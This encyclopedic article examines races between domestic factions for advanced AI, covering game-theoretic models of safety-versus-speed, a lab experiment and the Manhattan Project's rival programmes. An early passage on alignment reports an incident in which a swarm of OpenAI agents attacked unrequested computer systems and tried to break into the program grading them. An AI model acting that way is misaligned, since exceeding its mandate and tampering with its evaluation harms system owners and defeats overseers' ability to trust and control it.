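# Races Between Domestic Factions to Acquire Advanced AI

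## What a race inside one country or company is

A domestic race is a competition between factions under one government or management to reach a capability first. A faction is a group with its own leaders and interests inside a larger body, such as a company in a country, an agency in a government, or a team in a company. In recent years the capability has often been advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but armed services and weapons laboratories raced each other in much the same way long before that.

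The most visible of these races is between companies in one country. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the four biggest AI laboratories. All four belong to American companies and compete for the same customers, engineers and chips. Inside a government, ministries, armed services and intelligence agencies compete over who will buy, run or regulate AI. Inside a company, research teams compete over whose design the company will train and release. If Western efforts to build human-level AI were combined into a single project, teams within it could still race each other, as Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out.

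Factions at all three levels want money, computing power, skilled staff, an official mandate (the recognised right to do the work) and control of the finished system. A treasury or board can divide money between two rivals so that both can carry on, but it can rarely divide a mandate, or control of a system that only one of them has built. A faction that comes second in a contest for either may end up with nothing.

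### Some terms from AI

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. A model is a program produced by training, in which computers adjust billions of the program's internal numbers until it performs well on a very large set of examples and tasks.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites more than a decade of evidence for "scaling laws", the pattern that general capability rises with computing power. If more compute predictably produces a better model, whoever allocates the compute strongly influences who wins.

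Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misalignment as a system pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever its developers intended, and distinguishes it from misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates misalignment. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their performance.

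Recursive self-improvement is AI doing more and more of the work of building its successors. Amodei writes that it has been the main cause of drastically faster progress since about that same summer. It may also widen a small lead, because the company with the best model can use it to help build the next one. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that a leading project could gain decisive power this way, but thinks that outside oversight, or requiring the project to sell rivals access to nearly the best models, could prevent it.

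### How rivalry speeds work and how it slows it

Rivalry attracts resources. Investors who are unsure which company will win may back several, and a legislature may fund two agencies instead of one. Even people who doubt a race is real tend to agree. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) called the contest between the United States and China largely a convenient fiction, but one that "marshals money and minds".

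Several attempts also raise the chance that one succeeds early. If each of *n* independent projects has a probability *p* of success by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three projects with a 30 per cent chance each give about 66 per cent. This figure depends on the projects being independent. If all three rely on the same method and the method is wrong, they fail together, and the second and third have added almost nothing.

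Fear of coming second also drives a race. A company's leaders may prefer a slower pace but hurry because they expect their rivals to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leaders of American AI companies increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Grey and Segerie describe the usual result as pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing.

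A faction that depends on a budget from above also has a reason to exaggerate the threat its work is meant to counter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China while winning defence work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale, which prepares data for training AI, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The timing is consistent with exaggeration but doesn't prove it, since a company can profit from a threat its leaders sincerely believe in.

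However, rivals split resources that might achieve more in one project. *Why America Wins*, part of the forecasting group AI Futures Project's work on a scenario of AI development, argues that the compute inside a single project matters, not the national total. In its 2025 figures, the United States had about five times China's compute, but Google held only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI between 5 and 10 per cent. Whether splitting resources lowers the overall chance of success depends on how much it weakens each project. If one merged project had a 60 per cent chance of success by a given date, three independent projects would each need a chance of about 26 per cent to make it equally likely that at least one succeeds. Forethought warns that a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less, so it may achieve less than its combined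 resources suggest.

Secrecy also slows rivals down, because they repeat each other's failed experiments, and a team that has found a dangerous fault may not warn the others. These problems are probably smaller in AI than in weapons work, if Axios was right in 2025 that innovations spread broadly and quickly through the industry. Rivals can also obstruct one another directly. An agency can withhold data or an approval that another agency needs, a company can sue a competitor or hire away its engineers, and a team can argue in committee against a colleague's share of the chips.

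Rushing can slow a company down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and compares a steadier pace to that of a distance runner. These setbacks show that a company working at full speed cannot count on finishing sooner, though the list does not establish that rivalry caused them.

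Rivalry could make companies less careful about safety or more so. In a race to the bottom, competitors drop precautions to save time. In a race to the top, they copy one another's safety practices. Forethought gives some reasons this might happen. Companies have an incentive to scrutinise a competitor's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have an incentive to build safer products, but only to the extent that customers want safety and can recognise it. Safety is hard for customers to recognise, because they notice when a model gives bad answers but have little means of knowing how carefully its maker tested it for sabotage. Amodei says a race to the top has been one of Anthropic's aims from the beginning, but by September 2026 he had concluded that companies must also slow the growth of capability.

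### How a domestic race differs from a race between nations

Factions racing within one country or company are under a common authority. A company's management can order two teams to share their results, and a government can pass a law that binds every company. Forethought suggests a law barring companies from training a significantly more capable model without a central body's approval. Nations have no such authority above them, so they must negotiate a treaty and find ways to check that the others are keeping it.

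Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that this authority could strengthen a promise among companies by removing legal barriers to coordination, including any antitrust rules (the laws against collusion between competitors) that stand in the way. It could also write the agreed limits into law so that nobody defects, which matters because, in Leicht's judgement, a single major developer outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk as before. But the authority may be unwilling to act. Leicht noted in September 2026 that President Trump had indicated no interest in slowing the companies down.

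One reason for such reluctance is peculiar to domestic races, where somebody can always point to a rival abroad. Lawfare cites Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations", and the leader of a technology trade group, who defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as important in the race against China. When the heads of the big AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, Berkowitz reports.

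Competition with a foreign rival is a much stronger objection to some rules than to others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would set American developers back by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, while their advantage in compute is tenfold. If those numbers are right, foreign competition is a weak reason to reject testing requirements. It is still a serious objection to a long halt that only one country observes, which is why most people who want a halt ask for a mutual one.

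### An example with three companies

Suppose company A is one month ahead of its domestic rival, company B, and nine months ahead of the best foreign company. A will finish a powerful new model on 1 January if it does only the safety work already in its plan. How much more safety work can A do and still finish first?

| | Company A finishes | Company B finishes | Foreign company finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
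| Nobody adds safety work | 1 January | 1 February | 1 October |
| A alone adds one month | 1 February | 1 February | 1 October |
| A rule adds eight months for A and B | 1 September | 1 October | 1 October |
| A rule adds nine months for A and B | 1 October | 1 November | 1 October |

Acting alone, A can spend about one month before B catches up. Under a rule that binds both domestic companies, A can spend up to nine months. If the government also wants B to stay ahead of the foreign company, the limit is eight. More generally, let *d* be A's lead over its domestic rival and *f* its lead over the foreign one. When *f* is larger than *d*, the rule gives A up to *f* − *d* more time. When the foreign company is the closer competitor, a purely domestic rule gives A no extra time. Amodei applies the same reasoning to real companies, writing that the American lead over authoritarian governments,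 chiefly China's, limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

The example assumes that everyone knows the size of the leads, but estimates vary widely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said China may lag by up to nine months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate of four months for models that anyone can download. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives two to three months. With a foreign lead of two months, the rule in the example would gain company A one month instead of eight.

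It also assumes that the foreign company keeps its own schedule whatever A and B do. That could be wrong in either direction. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that part of Chinese capability comes from American models, notably through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. If American models improve more slowly, their imitators have less to copy, and the gap may close more slowly than it would on a fixed schedule. The gap could also close faster, as Parrack warns that stolen models or methods could wipe out much or all of a lead overnight.

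Months may not be the best measure of a lead. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, and estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Such a company could divert part of its compute to safety for a long time without falling behind. According to the Asia Society analysis, there is no finish line, because competitors can reproduce each advance. If that is right, being first on 1 October is worth much less than the example supposes.

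Finally, the example assumes that both domestic companies obey the rule and that the added months make the model safer. Amodei has changed his position on the second assumption. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Even the nine months in the example is shorter than that.

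To judge the effect of a real rivalry, one has to ask whether the work would have gone more slowly without it, since two competitors may work fast for other reasons. The builders of the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project had a world war to hurry them, and a frontier company's investors and customers would press for results even if it had no close rival. The useful comparison is with the same people and money under one direction, or with a period when the rival was absent. One also has to ask how the rivalry affected safety: which tests or precautions the competitors dropped to save time, which ones they added because a rival was watching, and whether anyone with authority over them both stepped in.

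## What models and an experiment say about rivals who share a risk

History rarely lets us compare how the same competitor behaves with and without a rival, but a formal model does. A modeler specifies what each competitor wants, knows and can do, then works out how fast and how carefully it would proceed. The results depend heavily on these assumptions, and the models below differ even on whether three competitors are more dangerous than two.

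The models and the experiment all include a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one competitor's speed imposes on the rest. Older economic models of patent races did not include such a risk.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on it. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

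A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. How careful can the leader be and still win?

1. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own level to just below *s* − Δ.
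2. If the second team stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*. That is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.
3. If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, and values that success at 1.
4. Overtaking therefore pays only when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the same reason. At that level, the second team no longer finds winning worth the extra risk.

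With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The second team's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team would expect 0.3 from staying behind and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake and the leader would lose. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The safety level depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so halving the enmity raises it as much as doubling the lead.

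The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know nobody's, including their own. In the second case, every team picks the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*) for *n* teams, again capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5.

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
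|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column, because the second-best team is then likely to be closer to the best. But adding teams can lower the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. With *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

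Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, because a team that knows its position can see when cutting precautions would be to its advantage. Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge at maximum enmity, but public knowledge is safer in the cases shown in the table.

The teams themselves lose by racing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and calculates a firm's expected payoff before anyone knows who is strongest. With two firms and enmity of 0.5, that payoff is three quarters of the average safety level. Two firms that know each other's capabilities can therefore expect about 0.44 each if they race and 0.75 each if something binds both to complete safety. Each would gain from a common rule that limits every competitor at once, although neither would keep to that limit alone.

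### Whether more rivals make a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams is usually the most helpful way to change how many there are. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different result by changing what the competitors win and what triggers the disaster. In his model, every player ends up with some version of the technology and uses it to compete for a prize. Looser restrictions make a player's version stronger, but disaster strikes everyone if the least restricted version passes an unknown threshold.

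The threshold depends only on the loosest restrictions any player adopts, so a player who is more careful than the most reckless one gains no safety and has a smaller chance of the prize. All players therefore adopt the same restrictions in equilibrium (a set of choices that no player gains by changing alone). The player who values victory most determines how strict these restrictions can be. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be completely reckless.

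A single developer is safer than two competitors, but adding a third competitor can reduce the risk. With more players, one that slightly relaxes its safety precautions is less likely to change who wins, so it has less to gain from doing so. According to Polborn's condition, two is the worst number of players whenever the most eager player values victory less than it fears the disaster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely.

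When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk changes direction at that same critical number. Below that number, extra resources can make development safer, because firms can spend them on precautions as well as speed.

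Much of the disagreement comes from whether new competitors bring their own resources. In Polborn's earlier model, they take no resources from anyone, and the only downside of restraint is lost competitive strength. In the later model, new and existing competitors share the same pool of resources. A government that splits one laboratory's budget between two laboratories is closer to the later model.

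### Stopping only if the rival stops

In the models above, each competitor chooses once and cannot respond to the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced firm's progress creates the danger, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

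While the danger is small compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever the other does. Later, when the danger outweighs the extra profit, both firms are better off if both stop. But a firm that stops alone still faces the danger from its rival's progress and also loses business to that rival, so it will stop only if it expects the other to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei each said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too.

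If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they can solve the problem without an agreement. Once one firm stops, its rival's own progress is the only remaining source of danger, so the rival prefers to stop too. Because both can foresee this, neither goes far beyond the point where stopping together becomes worthwhile.

A firm that stops racing keeps losing ground and stays exposed to disaster until its rival finds out. If that delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If time is measured in years, one numerical example assumes a 10 per cent discount rate and a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing, and the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. On those numbers, slow detection alone would hardly ever keep two rational firms racing.

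Distrust does much more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms can cooperate by both stopping on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But it also tempts each firm to ignore the agreed date and keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

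This is how better monitoring can first make things worse. In the same example, again read in years, take a firm that gives its rival only about an 8 per cent chance of being rational:

- If news takes more than about 28 months on average, stopping on an agreed date can work, though racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Between about 28 and 7 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Below about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

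In this example, cooperation survives such deep distrust only because racing is so deadly. The particular dates mean little, but the middle range should concern anyone who would improve monitoring in small steps, because there better monitoring removes one form of cooperation before it makes the other possible. The paper also notes that its limit on the race depends on firms stopping for good. If firms can resume, the threat of resuming may sustain either restraint or a longer race.

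A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to slow down, pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is a firm's top speed. The danger arises only while the leader's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing here means that both firms advance at the same speed as safety knowledge.

Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. The outcome depends on how a particular average of the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs.

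| Hazard of racing | What the two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not permanent racing from every position |

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore lets capability advance safely at a higher speed and makes firms more willing to keep to that speed. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

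Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm deploys its internal models after a fixed delay, and that the models become visible to its rival, earn money and create danger only once deployed. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the delay and keeps it when the rival responds by racing. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and *g* = 0.5, the longest delay that pacing survives is about 0.09 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at 0.9, where one unit is the time a firm at top speed needs to gain one unit of capability. Pacing fails at any delay when the danger is low, and can survive any delay when the danger is high enough.

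This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model the risk is lowest when teams have no information. But those teams set their precautions only once, so information can only show a team when it would gain by cutting them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's moves, and a firm can reward a rival's restraint only if it sees it.

### Three companies and a common rule

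*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race between frontier AI companies and gives estimates in months and probabilities. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

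The companies go faster than they would if they chose their speeds jointly, for two reasons. First, they are competing for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. Second, a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain, but each company counts only its own share of that loss when choosing its speed.

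One more month of delay gives safety research time to reduce the later danger, and Gan calls the reduction in cumulative hazard the value of a month. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all the companies to maximise their joint payoff, the only drawback of delay is the monthly discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. The companies should wait whenever the value of a month is at least *r*.

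A racing company counts only 1/*N* of the reduction, where *N* is the number of companies. It also gives up some of its chance of the prize. It will therefore wait only if the value of a month is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *κ* measures how much a head start matters and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three companies, *κ* = 7.5 per cent a month and *π* = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 per cent, some 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

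| Case in Gan's baseline | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

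In the model, the companies' compute doubles every six months whatever they decide. After 69 months they have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start, so a research share of 0.06 per cent, which looks like a complete halt, is still more compute than their entire original stock.

Combining the common rule with a safety share of 25 per cent instead of 5 lowers the probability of catastrophe further, to 4.1 per cent. Raising the safety share without limiting speed has much less effect. The companies then race harder, putting all the remaining 75 per cent of their compute into capability research, and the probability is still 53.6 per cent.

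The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the judgement that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He assumed the 50 per cent research share, the discount rate and the size of the prize, then chose *κ* so that three racing companies would settle on 50 per cent. The model can therefore show how much slower these companies would go under a common rule if the assumptions hold, but not that real companies race this fast.

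The common rule reduces the risk by less if racing is less dangerous to begin with. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest also becomes the smaller of the two forces behind the gap, accounting for 44 per cent of it, compared with about 65 per cent in the baseline. These shares are averaged over both orders in which Gan removes the forces.

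The calibration fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. In either case, no value of *κ* makes companies choose the 50 per cent research share. Companies still race in these cases. With *κ* at its baseline value, companies facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race at the maximum speed the model allows. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10 per cent, which are too low for the calibration to work. Gan replies that his probability should be higher than theirs because it assumes a takeoff at full speed.

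One company's restraint has a weak effect. If only one company adopts the research share of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the improvement that the rule would bring if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, and find that a credible commitment by one firm leads its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize, and when the prize is smaller they respond to a little restraint by speeding up. Gan also expects no slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

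Complete openness would slow the companies as much as a common rule would. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all would advance together and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also move the whole industry's frontier, so each would weigh the full danger against its own gain from advanced AI arriving earlier. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information does not apply here, because these companies would share the capability itself, not just news of who has it. Gan lists the practical obstacles: companies publish late, keep some work private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

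### People in a simulated race

All these results concern calculating competitors. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe; against an unsafe rival, 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe.

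The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the experiment's currency, or 50 in a tie. But a player who won or tied could have a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

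The researchers analysed 338 participants in 172 pairs. Before collecting the data, they registered two main predictions: people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. But the rate of unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the two groups, and scores on a standard test of risk preferences did not significantly predict choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

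Further analysis found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice were slightly higher with a lead. The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks, because a player who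 lost the race faced no setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns are associations, not proof of cause. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without one. The most important limitation for the models is that an unsafe choice could ruin only the player who made it. The experiment is therefore evidence about matching a rival's risks, but it provides little evidence about how people behave when their own haste endangers everyone.

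### Which assumptions fit factions under one authority

Agencies that share one budget, or teams that share one company's chips, most closely match the groups drawing on a fixed pool that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors describe. Rival companies are more like the competitors in Gan's model, because they raise much of their own money and buy their own compute.

Enmity is harder to estimate. Two teams in one company may both profit when either succeeds, which suggests low enmity. But if the loser ends up with nothing, a rival's success can feel much like failure. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in a real organisation one embittered team may be enough to start a race. Teams also differ in their beliefs about the danger. In Polborn's model, the most eager player sets the level of risk for everyone, and a team that believed the danger was imaginary would have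 the same effect unless someone above it intervened.

An authority over the rivals can often change the prize. In Gan's model, cutting the prize alone from a half to a quarter of what the industry stands to gain reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 48.7 per cent. A manager can do something similar by promising the losing team a part in the next project. A government has less control over what two companies win from their customers.

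An authority over both sides can also inspect them and order both to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, each firm must judge whether its rival will reciprocate, but under an enforceable order it would only need to judge whether the authority will act. This assumes the authority can see what the firms are developing, and hidden internal models are as much a problem for a regulator as for a competitor.

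None of these models treats the authority as a player with aims of its own. Gan's common rule serves the companies' joint interest and leaves out consumers' interests and the losses a catastrophe would inflict on everyone else. A government that counted those losses might want a slower pace than the rule allows, but one that feared a foreign rival might want a faster pace and so might value the race between its own factions.

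## The atomic bomb programmes of the Second World War

During the Second World War, the American government feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, so it paid several domestic groups of scientists to compete at making the explosive material by different methods. From 1942 nearly all of them worked under one command, the US Army's Manhattan Project. Germany and Japan also divided the work among rival groups, but neither country came close to building a bomb.

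An atomic bomb releases energy by fission. A neutron (an uncharged particle) splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which gives off more neutrons, and these split more atoms in a chain reaction. Two materials were suitable, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so enriching uranium (raising the share of uranium-235) took a vast industrial plant. Plutonium forms from uranium in a nuclear reactor, and chemists can extract it far more easily.

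### From committees to Army command

German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes how Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on extremely powerful bombs. In October 1939 Roosevelt set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee's first transfer of money from the Army and Navy was $6,000, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

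*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) describes the early American effort as badly run and short of resources. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a uranium bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to America to find out why nobody had replied, and told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence what the British had found. Lawrence pressed the case in Washington, and in October Roosevelt approved a larger effort.

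An executive committee of scientists replaced the uranium committee in June 1942. The Army created its Manhattan District in August, and Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge in September. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN* dates his approval of a 59,000-acre site in Tennessee to 19 September, before Roosevelt had formally authorised the project.

By Ord's count, the government spent $15 million in the three years before Groves took charge and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. The total was about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, but that was no more than the United States spent on nine days of the war. Contractors employed some 125,000 people at the peak in June 1944, and about half a million worked on the project at some point.

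It is unclear how much of this change was due to the single command, because the budget grew more than a hundredfold at the same time and Groves was an exceptionally able manager. Rivalry does not explain the slow start. The early committee had too little money for anyone to fight over, and its worst failure was that its chairman left an important report in his files.

### The Navy's exclusion

The Navy had taken an early interest in uranium because it wanted reactors to drive submarines. Ross Gunn of the Naval Research Laboratory sat on the uranium committee, and the laboratory supported Philip Abelson, a young physicist who was trying to enrich uranium by liquid thermal diffusion.

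In March 1942 Roosevelt directed the Army to run the bomb project without the Navy, on the advice of Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. Bush got on better with the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, than with Admiral Harold Bowen of the Naval Research Laboratory, who accused Bush's office of diverting the laboratory's funds. Gunn lost his seat when the executive committee took over that June. The Army project shut out the Navy's own research, but individual naval officers still held important posts. A rear admiral sat on the committee that supervised Groves, and Captain William Parsons ran ordnance work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

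The Navy's research continued anyway, in competition with the Army's, according to the Naval Submarine League. The two sides obstructed each other in small ways. In January 1943, Bush refused Gunn's request for information on reactor design. Gunn did not know that a team in Chicago had already built a working reactor. In October, Groves turned down a Navy order for uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in Abelson's process. The Army reluctantly filled the order after being reminded that the Navy had developed the method of producing the compound.

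### Several routes to one bomb

In 1942 nobody could tell which way of making bomb material would work. The Army project first pursued four of the five methods below, and added the fifth, Abelson's, in 1944. The shares are Ord's figures for spending on the production plants, as a percentage of all spending.

| Method | How it worked | Leading advocates | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bent the paths of lighter atoms more sharply | Ernest Lawrence, Berkeley | 24% | Last stage of enrichment |
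| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules passed faster through a porous barrier | Harold Urey and John Dunning, Columbia | 26% | Middle stage |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules gathered near a hot wall | Philip Abelson, Navy | 1% | First stage |
| Centrifuge | Spinning threw heavier molecules outwards | Jesse Beams, Virginia | No plant | Abandoned |
| Plutonium | Reactors made it from natural uranium | Arthur Compton, Chicago | 20% | Nagasaki bomb |

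Groves pursued several approaches at once, where a manager with less money would have backed the best prospect and kept the others in reserve. Ord explains that time was scarcer than money, since the bomb had to be ready before Germany's and before the war ended by other means. Physicists were scarcer still, but the uranium plants mostly needed construction workers and operators, which left scientists free to work on plutonium. Theoretical and practical science together took only about 8 per cent of the budget.

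These methods were nearly independent, so each added substantially to the chance of success. Gaseous diffusion depended on a barrier that was very hard to make, electromagnetic separation on huge, unreliable magnets, and plutonium on reactors that nobody had yet run at scale. The methods' advocates competed for priority and materials, but they had the same customer, and a physicist whose method lost could move to another part of the project. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the enmity between them was low.

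### Thermal diffusion

Early in 1943, a group from the executive committee assessed whether Abelson's process could make bomb-grade uranium. To produce a kilogram a day, a plant would need 21,800 columns, each 36 feet high, and would run for 600 days before its output settled. It could produce nothing before 1946. Eger Murphree, a member of the group, suggested using the process only for the first stage of enrichment, in place of part of the gaseous diffusion plant, but the committee decided against it.

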